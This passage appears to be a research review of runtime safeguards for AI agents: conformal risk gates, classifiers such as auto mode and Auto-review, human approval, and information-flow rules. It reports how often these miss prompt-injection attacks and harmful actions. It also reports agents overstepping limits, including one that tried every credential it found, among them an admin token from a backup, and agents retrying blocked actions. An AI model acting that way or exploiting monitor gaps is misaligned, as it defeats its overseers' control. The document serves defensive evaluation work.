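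The main result for a 1% budget uses the diagnostic score. Across the six models, 0.0–0.3% of targets were both violated and allowed, and agents completed 9.4–14.9% of their tasks when the gate rejected every call it flagged. The paper reports an average completion rate of 35.1% without a gate. When gates used a single threshold for all roles, agents completed more tasks on most models, but violation rates often exceeded the 1% target budget and reached as high as 21.2%. Some of these gates gave extra weight to risky or rare roles.

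With the deployable score and a 2% budget, the violation rate was 0.0–0.2%, and the gate blocked or altered 8.4–26.1% of harmless arguments. With the diagnostic score, it blocked or altered about as many, 8.8–25.0%.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* leaves unclear how many tasks agents complete with the deployable score. It reports an average of 9.9% when the gate rejects flagged calls, 25.2% when the gate restores trusted values instead, and 27.2% for a fixed threshold. However, all three figures match, to the decimal, the averages of a per-model table that the paper attributes to the diagnostic score, so one of the two labels is probably wrong.

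The violation rates are also imprecise because they rest on little data. In the per-model results, no model had an observed violation among its test targets, but the exact confidence bound on the true rate was as high as 2.1%, about twice the budget. There are even fewer data for credentials. The smallest budget that the calibration sets could support for credentials alone averaged 6.7% for GPT-4o, the best case, and 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. All six models together supplied about 91 credentials, but establishing a 1% bound with 95% confidence requires about 300, even if none is violated.

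The method also needs the correct role for each argument. Target violations rose to 1.9% when the researchers assigned wrong roles to 10% of the arguments, and to 4.5% when they did so for 30%. A developer therefore has to check how a new tool's arguments map onto the roles before relying on the thresholds.

### New attacks, new models and unfamiliar tools

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* next calibrated the thresholds on one source and applied them unchanged in eight other conditions, each with a new model or a new kind of attack. The role-specific conformal gate met the 2% target budget in all eight conditions across 20 random repetitions, with no violations. A fixed threshold modelled on PACT, a system that tracks the origin of each argument, met the budget in 61% of cases on average.

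That success came from treating targets separately and strictly, not from conformal calibration. A gate with a separate fixed threshold for each role and no conformal correction also met the budget every time and had no violations, while a conformal gate with one threshold for all roles met it in only 57.5% of cases. The role-specific conformal gate blocked or altered 30.6% of harmless arguments under these conditions, compared with 6.6% for the PACT-style threshold.

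The correction did matter when the researchers recalibrated on data from the new conditions. Role-specific gates met the budget in 97.5% of cases with the correction and 89.4% without it. Both rates were lower than under the old thresholds, which were stricter than the new conditions required. Recalibration uses more of the budget, so some test samples exceed it by chance.

A harder test left out one of AgentDojo's four areas at a time, so that the gate was tested on new tools. The role-specific conformal gate stayed within the 2% budget in all 24 combinations of model and area, with a worst violation rate of 1.5%. The same gate without the correction stayed within budget in 19 combinations, and the PACT-style threshold did so in 14. This is good evidence that separate thresholds carry over to new tools, although the theorem doesn't cover this case. However, the conformal gate also interfered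 with 42.2% of harmless arguments, which would make many unfamiliar tools tedious to use.

The tests with adaptive attackers give weaker support. The attacker chose the least detectable successful prompt from several candidates, including types of attack absent from the calibration data. Target violations stayed at 0.0% with the conformal gate and reached 3.6–6.5% with the PACT-style threshold. But the attacker could not use the model's gradients to optimise the wording, and choosing from a few candidates is a weaker attack than a long search for wordings that pass.

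One comparison unfairly favours the conformal gate. The researchers tested it and the PACT-style threshold against new attacks that avoided leaving the attacker's exact text in view, but they recalibrated only the conformal gate on those attacks. Under the PACT-style threshold, 4.8% of all targets were both violated and allowed on average, and 60% in the worst case. Under the conformal gate, the figure stayed below 0.1%.

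### Failures earlier in the run

*ToolChain-CRC* addresses a different failure, in which an agent retrieves the wrong document or misuses a tool and then writes a plausible answer. A score for the final answer alone can miss this, so the method combines scores for retrieval, tool use and the answer into one score per run. When the data change, it gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current ones and becomes stricter when few do.

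The experiments use simulated runs and SQuAD, a public collection of questions about short passages. In each test, the researchers made retrieval or tool use worse partway through. For runs after the change, the table shows the share that contained a failure and that the gate accepted, with the intervention rate in brackets. The target was 8%.

| Test | Final-answer score | Whole-run score | Whole-run score with weighting |
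|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tool chain | 10.4% (56.8%) | 1.3% (64.3%) | 0.6% (67.7%) |
| Simulated retrieval and tools | 10.4% (75.1%) | 0.4% (81.3%) | 0.3% (85.2%) |
| SQuAD passages | 31.7% (45.1%) | 0.0% (68.4%) | 0.0% (68.6%) |
| SQuAD question answering | 12.2% (58.8%) | 1.0% (55.0%) | 1.0% (58.1%) |
| SQuAD "live agent" | 35.5% (56.4%) | 22.9% (not stated) | 5.5% (86.4%) |

In the first two rows, the intervention rates also include the period before the change.

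Scoring the whole run made the largest difference in the first four tests, while the weighting added little. In the question-answering test, the whole-run score led to fewer failures and fewer interventions than the final-answer score. In the last test, only the weighted version met the target.

A final-answer score does not have to fail in this way. If a developer calibrated it against labels for the whole run, CRC would keep accepted failures within the budget on exchangeable data, but it would require more interventions. All the risks in the table were measured after the change, so they do not separate the effect of what the score misses from the effect of the change itself.

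The "live agent" is a program that retrieves a SQuAD passage, sometimes calls a counting tool and checks whether the passage supports the answer. It does not call a commercial language model. After the change, retrieval failed in 91.4% of tasks, so almost any gate would have to stop most runs. With weighting, the gate accepted 13.6% of tasks. By the definition of the loss, the 5.5% is a share of all tasks, which implies that about 40% of the accepted runs contained a failure. The gate met its target, but users could not have trusted the answers they received.

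*ToolChain-CRC* also estimates how far its bound could be off when the data change. In one simulated test, the median allowance for this error added 67.5 percentage points to the 8% target, while the measured risk was 0.3%. The resulting bound of 75.5% is useless as a guarantee, but it works as a warning that the calibration runs no longer resemble current ones, which is how the paper recommends using it.

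The method includes an alarm that can stop a run before the agent answers. It multiplies together the evidence from each step that losses exceed the budget, and goes off when the product reaches 1/δ, where δ is the maximum false-alarm probability. If that probability is to be at most 5%, the threshold is 20. The calculation needs the actual loss at each step, which often becomes known only after an audit. None of the experiments tests the alarm separately. In two other papers from 2026, Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro study conformal bounds that stay valid as data arrive, and Khosravi and Huo study such bounds for language models that choose when to act.

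### A better risk score without a budget

*ToolChain-CRC* combines step scores in a way that makes long routine runs look dangerous. *TRACER* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a score that focuses on the worst moments of a run. It only estimates risk and has no conformal threshold or harm budget.

The score combines four signals at each step:

- how improbable the model found its own words, leaving out common words and numbers
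- how closely the agent repeats one of its recent messages
- how poorly a tool's result matches the agent's request
- how poorly the user's reply matches the agent's last message

The step's risk is the largest of the four after weighting. The run's risk is a weighted average of its highest step risk and the mean of its top few step risks. Fifty steps that each have a risk of 0.05 therefore give a run risk of 0.05, whereas the product formula in *ToolChain-CRC* gives 0.92.

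Tayebati and colleagues tested the score on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the agent and a simulated user both have tools. It has 50 airline tasks, 115 retail tasks and 114 telecom tasks. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini as agents, giving nine combinations of agent and domain. The score predicted failed tasks with an AUC between 0.67 and 0.81. In each combination, it beat the best existing measure, whose AUC was between 0.53 and 0.69. Taking the largest signal also beat adding the signals in every combination, though often by only 0.01 or 0.02.

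The lead is consistent, but some individual differences are uncertain. If half of 50 airline tasks fail, an AUC of about 0.73 has a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.14. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lead over the best alternative on airline tasks was only 0.06.

Early detection is the most attractive result for a gate. On retail tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score crossed its alarm threshold within the first fifth of the run in 97.3% of failed tasks. Tayebati and colleagues give no matching figure for successful tasks, and it could be high. The AUC for this model on retail tasks was 0.67, so if a threshold on the full-run score caught 97.3% of failures, at least 31% of successful runs would exceed it too.

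The labels are a larger obstacle to using the score for action gates. In τ²-bench, a failure is an unsolved task. A run therefore counts as a failure if the agent wrongly refuses a refund, even if it causes none of the harms in the ledger of Yu and colleagues, and as a success if the agent solves its task but also leaks a customer's address. Nobody has shown that repetition and confusion predict harmful runs that solve the task. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions may do so fluently, with every tool result matching its request.

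A developer could test this by computing the score on AgentDojo logs with a harm ledger and calibrating it with each whole run as one case. The score uses the probabilities the model assigned to its words, although a version could be built without them. A single τ²-bench domain would be too small for a strict budget. Even with all 115 retail tasks as calibration cases, CRC at a 1% budget would allow no harmful runs among them.

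### Budgets met, autonomy lost and sample sizes

The next table reports each experiment in its own units, so a lower harm rate in one row does not mean that its gate is safer than another row's. For example, a 1% limit on violated targets does not limit harm through other arguments.

| Test | Budget and measured rate | Cost to the agent's autonomy | Calibration data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5 | 5% of runs with harm; measured 3.5% | Tasks completed unaided fell from 43.6% to about 17% | 492 runs |
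| Yu and colleagues, Qwen3 | 5% of runs with harm; measured 4.1% | The gate stopped about 99% of runs | 492 runs |
| *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, diagnostic score | 1% of targets violated and allowed; measured 0.0–0.3% | Agents completed 9.4–14.9% of tasks | 145–531 targets per model |
| *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, deployable score | 2% of targets violated and allowed; measured 0.0–0.2% | The gate blocked or altered 8.4–26.1% of harmless arguments | 145–531 targets per model |
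| *ToolChain-CRC*, "live agent" with weighting | 8% of runs accepted despite a failure; measured 5.5% | The gate intervened in 86.4% of runs | Equivalent to about 321 equally weighted runs |
| Tayebati and colleagues | No budget; AUC 0.67–0.81 for failed tasks | Not measured for a gate | No conformal calibration; 50–115 tasks per domain |

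## Heuristic guardrails and fixed rules in tests and in use

Conformal gates in the replay tests met strict budgets largely by stopping the agents' work. Companies that ship agents use other safeguards, which interrupt far less but have no stated bound on risk. Most published error rates for these safeguards are for coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer.

### Permission rules and written instructions

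A permission rule controls actions by fixed features, such as the command, file path or web domain. By default, OpenAI's coding agent Codex may edit files in one folder and run local commands, but it needs approval to use the network. Such a rule works best against harms that its boundary makes impossible. An agent without network access can't send a private file anywhere, however an attacker words the request. In an illustrative count from use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the boundary and needed no approval (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

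Fixed rules miss any harm that depends on something they don't check. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers write in plain text for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A classifier labeled 16.6% of them as enforceable by the product's built-in controls, and the share was well below that under human labels. For example, "Never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, which no permission pattern checks.

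The agent itself has to follow the remaining instructions. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), four coding agents with neutral instructions and no gate crossed a boundary in only 4 of 60 runs. An enforced gate denied requests in 5 of 90 steps. One agent was refused seven times while it tried to clear a calendar lock with every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file. Because crossings were so rare, the study's pre-written analysis returned "no verdict" throughout, and the study doesn't establish how much the written rules helped.

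### Safeguards that read only the command

The command "make clean" runs whatever a project's build file lists under "clean". This might delete only temporary files in one project but also delete the source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why safeguards that read only text miss many harms.

Several safeguards were compared on the same agent, GLM-5.3-Flash. The first benchmark, SABER, has 682 tasks in which a careless or misled agent would leak data, delete files or weaken security. The second, YoloFS-Ext, has 102 tasks in which a tool the user asks for secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each YoloFS-Ext task is paired with a harmless version that has the same request and command.

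| Safeguard | SABER tasks ending in harm | Hidden-harm tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE: rules, with a model for unclear cases | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard: trained classifier | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b: trained classifier | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B: trained classifier | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0% |
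| YoloFS: the agent reviews its own changes | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode, run on an OpenAI model | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper: a critic that receives the command's effects | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Trained classifiers work best when the wording of a request reveals the danger, and they need little enough compute to run on every action, but they helped little on these tasks. Each system ran each task only once, so small differences mean nothing. For example, Qwen3Guard blocked no command in the second benchmark, yet harm was four points lower than with no safeguard. Blocking alone can't explain TS-Guard's 94.1% or the rise in harm with the keyword gate in the phone tests, so the agent must have behaved differently in those runs.

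YoloFS tests a self-check under the best conditions, because the agent receives a summary of what its command changed and can undo the changes. In the hidden-harm tasks, the agent undid changes in 66 of 102 runs, and 33 of the other 36 runs ended in harm. Undoing changes also can't reverse some harms, such as sending out a password.

Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command in a copy of the workspace without network access and records which files it changed and which connections it tried to open. A critic then compares these effects with the user's request, and the system either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. Giving the critic this record reduced the share of hidden-harm tasks that ended in harm from 17.6% to 7.8%, and the share of matching harmless tasks that it blocked from 61.8% to 1.0%.

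Conformal calibration would not have closed that gap. Half of the cases in the second benchmark are harmful, so a score based only on the request and command could meet a 5% executed-harm budget only by stopping at least 90% of the harmless twins. Caper's gain comes from better evidence, as did the gain Yu and colleagues got on constructed leaks by recording where data came from. But Caper's gain applies only to effects that a program can rehearse. A bank transfer takes effect outside the sandbox, so restoring the file system doesn't reverse it.

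### Auto mode and Auto-review

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode that replaces most requests for a user's approval with a model's decision. Read-only tools run immediately, and so do edits to files inside the project folder, because developers can usually reverse them. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, a language model with more than twenty rules on what to block.

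The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could sway its decision towards approval, or the tools' results, where attackers can hide instructions. A fast filter first gives a yes or no, and the model reasons at length only about actions that the filter flags. After a refusal, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system escalates to a person.

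Auto mode performs best in ordinary use, where it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. Its miss rate depends heavily on which dangerous cases a test includes. Besides Anthropic's own tests, the table below includes one from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) and two from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

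| Source of the dangerous cases | Number of cases | Missed by auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions that went beyond the user's request (Anthropic) | 52 | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out (Anthropic) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands planted in a study of human reviewers (Anthropic) | 1,053 | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements (Anthropic) | not stated | 7% |
| Ambiguous requests, all unsafe actions (Ji and colleagues) | 142 | 81.0% |
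| Ambiguous requests, only actions the classifier evaluated (Ji and colleagues) | 91 | 70.3% |

Even the first figure is imprecise, because nine misses in 52 cases are compatible with a true rate between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic also tuned the fast filter on this set, so the result may look better than it would on new cases.

Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", where similar jobs belong to other people. They say their rate is not comparable with Anthropic's because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Of the 142 unsafe actions, 51 were file edits that auto mode allows without sending them to the classifier. When a command-line tool was missing, the agent instead edited the file that listed the jobs or stored objects.

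By their counts, auto mode blocked 27 of 142 unsafe actions (19.0%) and 22 of 111 safe ones (19.8%), so overall its verdicts carried almost no information about safety. The verdicts were more informative for job cancellation, where auto mode blocked 15 of 32 unsafe actions (46.9%) and 6 of 57 safe ones (10.5%). A language model labeled the actions as safe or unsafe, and human review matched its labels in 44 of 50 cases.

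A developer who read only the 17% figure would badly misjudge a workload like this one. A conformal threshold would be just as unreliable if the cases changed in this way, but the exchangeability condition at least makes explicit that its guarantee depends on the cases.

OpenAI's counterpart is Auto-review, in which a second agent judges requests to leave the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the main agent keeps the same limits and only the reviewer changes. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewing agent approved 99.1% of these requests in OpenAI's internal traffic. On synthetic tests, it refused 90.3% of actions that went too far and 99.3% of those that followed injected instructions. The 99.3% figure covers three kinds of attack and falls to 90.2% when deletions and data tampering are included, partly because the reviewer judged some of those cases too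 minor to stop. The post gives no case counts, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval.

Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, compared the two products' resistance to injected instructions by running 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, and 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without a reviewer, the rates were 0.09% for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore cut successful attacks by more than two thirds. Nearly all the attacks on the Claude models failed even without a reviewer, so the test provides little evidence of what auto mode's classifier adds. Repeated runs of one scenario are also not independent, and if only the 72 scenarios count as independent, zero successes are compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

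None of these accounts by Anthropic and OpenAI describes a conformal threshold or a risk budget. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) describes a product that routes risky agent actions to review, and states that the product has no full conformal pipeline. These are only three products, and another vendor may use conformal calibration without publishing that it does.

### People who approve without reading

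Human confirmation works best when the person knows something the software can't, such as which of two colleagues a message is for. It also takes a lot of the person's attention. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes Claude Code as asking for permission to run commands and edit files. Anthropic first reported that users accept 93% of such requests, and later reported 97%.

A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99% were safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which shows that they do read some requests. But by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

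Anthropic measured attention to permission requests with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more requests. Auto mode blocked the command in 937 (89.0%) of the same cases.

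The testers knew they were under evaluation but had no code of their own at stake, so the 13.6% may not apply to developers at work. The study also comes from the company that sells the alternative. But the setting alone doesn't easily explain the size of the gap or the decline over a session. In a second comparison, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have done different work.

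Anthropic made auto mode the default for several plans in August 2026. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. These figures all come from coding agents, and people may read a browser agent's request to pay €400 more carefully than a coding agent's fiftieth shell command of the day.

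### Rules on where information may flow

Information-flow rules restrict what text from outside can influence, rather than trying to recognise an attack. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL, in which one language model turns the user's request into a short program that fixes which tools run and in what order. A second model, which can't call tools, reads the untrusted text and returns values to that program. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) adds that an interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks the policy before every tool call, which stops an email from replacing the recipient.

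*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which gives data two labels, one for whether they are trusted and one for who may read them. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted text counts as untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Cleo may read one document and Ben, Cleo and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cleo may read a summary of both.

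Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a manager. FIDES stores the emails in a variable that the planning model can't read, so an order in an email to write to someone else never reaches that model. A separate model without tools writes the summary into another variable. The planning model then calls the messaging tool with the manager's address from the user's request and the name of the variable that holds the summary. A policy can require a trusted recipient and still allow an untrusted message body.

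With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Its protection is structural, so it extends to attacks that nobody has written yet, provided the labels and policies are correct. Costa and colleagues prove that secret data can't flow directly to a place outsiders can observe, but an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls. A model can also misread a trusted request and message the wrong manager, and a false statement in an email can end up in a summary.

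The rule also blocks some legitimate tasks, because they need the flow it forbids. When a user says "pay this invoice", the account number has to come from the invoice. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 7 of 21 Slack tasks in AgentDojo with its policies in force. A similar system completed 15 tasks without its policies and 8 with them, and its developers said that many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

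In *SPA* (2026), the agent commits to a plan before it reads any tool results. With that design alone, only 4 of 949 attacks succeeded. Adding flow rules stopped those four but cut task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. When planning already stops nearly all attacks, the added security doesn't justify that loss for most users, though it might for a bank, since all four attacks were on banking tasks.

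Other designs lose less task completion. Under the same enforced policies, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner with GPT-4o and 16% more with the reasoning model o1. *APPA* (2026), which offers registered ways to continue after a block, reports 64.2–91% task completion and no successful attack in 1,320 guarded runs. User confirmation can also permit some otherwise forbidden flows, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) still lost 8.6 percentage points of task completion with simulated approvals. A real user might well approve the attacker's account number as readily as the correct one.

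### What calibration adds to a measured error rate

Heuristic guardrails can be more accurate than the risk estimator in a conformal gate, and some already produce a score that a developer could calibrate. Caper's critic, for example, returns a confidence with each verdict. A developer could also calibrate the probability that auto mode's fast filter assigns to "block".

Anthropic's auto mode shows the tradeoff between missing dangerous actions and blocking ordinary ones. Its fast filter alone missed 6.6% of the 52 real dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. The full two-stage system missed 17% and wrongly blocked 0.4%. Anthropic accepted the extra misses to reduce interruptions. OpenAI made a similar choice for its automated code reviewer, reasoning that people bypass a safeguard that raises too many false alarms. With a risk budget, a developer would instead set the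 acceptable miss rate first, then choose the setting that meets it with the fewest interruptions.

Fifty-two new cases of this kind would be enough for a rough calibration. Since all are harmful, CRC would bound the share of harmful actions that the gate executes. A 20% limit on that share allows 9 misses in 52 cases, and a 10% limit allows 4. The lowest limit that 52 cases could support is 1/53, or 1.9%. The existing 52 are unsuitable for this because Anthropic tuned the system on them.

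A developer who is content with the current threshold can get nearly the same assurance by measuring its error rate. If a fixed critic runs on 3,000 independent, typical proposals, and 12 of them are harmful and executed, the executed-harm rate is below 0.65% with 95% confidence, which meets a 1% budget. Unlike CRC's average bound, this bound applies to the specific gate in use. The same measurement also works for yes-or-no safeguards and for combinations of safeguards.

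CRC adds a rule for moving the threshold. On the same 3,000 cases, a 1% budget allows 29 executed harms and the gate let through 12, so the developer could loosen it and let the agent do more on its own. If the count had been 60, the measurement would only have shown that the gate fails, while CRC would have returned a stricter threshold. If a developer tries several thresholds on the same cases and reports an ordinary confidence interval for the best one, the interval no longer has its stated confidence. CRC and *Learn then Test* account for that search. Calibration and measurement fail in the same way when labels miss harms or the workload changes.

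Fixed rules can hold the rate of a violation at exactly zero, which neither heuristic guardrails nor conformal risk control can do. If a rule that forbids untrusted text from setting a recipient works, it blocks that route to harm in every case, even against an attacker who has studied the rule. But such rules are all-or-nothing, and *Beyond Aggregate Risk* notes that these systems offer neither an adjustable budget for violations nor a statistical bound on those that remain. The paper's own tests don't settle which approach is better, because they use versions inspired by CaMeL and FIDES rather than full reproductions.

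Developers can use a fixed rule to block some actions and a gate with threshold τ to judge the rest. The loss is then 1 only when an action is harmful, the rule allows it and its score is at most τ. Raising τ still can't lower this loss, so CRC applies to the combination. The rule removes the harms that its designers can define exactly, and the budget limits the remaining labelled harms, such as a payment of the wrong amount to the right person.

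### The cost of asking and the harm after the handover

Each abstention takes someone's time. In the OpenAI example, manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times in 10,000 actions. Auto-review refused 7 of those requests. The agent found another way in 4 of these cases and stopped to ask a person in the other 3. If each request takes 15 seconds to read, users would spend three hours reading requests under manual approval and 45 seconds under auto-review.

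With a 1% budget, the good estimator from the earlier invented example would hold back 588 of 10,000 actions, 300 of them harmful, and let 100 harmful actions through. If all 588 go to reviewers who refuse 13.6% of dangerous requests, the reviewers approve about 259 of the 300 harmful ones, which brings the total to 359 executed harms, or 3.6% of all actions. The gate still meets its 1% bound, but the user suffers more than three times the budgeted harm, and reviewers handle about fourteen requests for each harm they prevent.

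A warning beside each request might make reviewers more careful, and a second automatic check would be less prone to fatigue. Even a check that caught 89% of the 300 harmful actions held back would leave 133 harmful actions executed, or 1.3%. Refusing every held-back action would keep the rate at 1% but would also block the 288 harmless ones.

The theorem is difficult to extend to cover the reviewer because the reviewer's attention depends on the threshold. In a session with ten dangerous actions, a strict gate might hold back nine for review but send so many requests that the reviewer refuses only 5% of the dangerous ones, which prevents 0.45 harms on average. A looser gate might hold back four, and a less tired reviewer might refuse 17% of them, which prevents 0.68. The stricter gate then leads to more harm, so the combined loss is not monotone and the proof no longer applies.

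An agent that keeps trying after a refusal raises a similar problem. If auto mode misses each dangerous action with probability 17%, and an agent tries three independent variants of an action, the chance that at least one gets through is 43%. The true figure is probably lower because variants of one command are unlikely to be independent, but the single-action rate still understates the risk from a persistent agent.

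A company can still measure what happens after the handover by keeping the threshold fixed and planting dangerous-looking requests that do nothing if approved among the real ones, as Anthropic did with its testers. With 1,053 planted requests, the 13.6% refusal rate has a margin of error of about two percentage points. The estimate holds only while reviewers receive about as many requests as they did during the test, so the company needs to repeat the test each time it changes the threshold.
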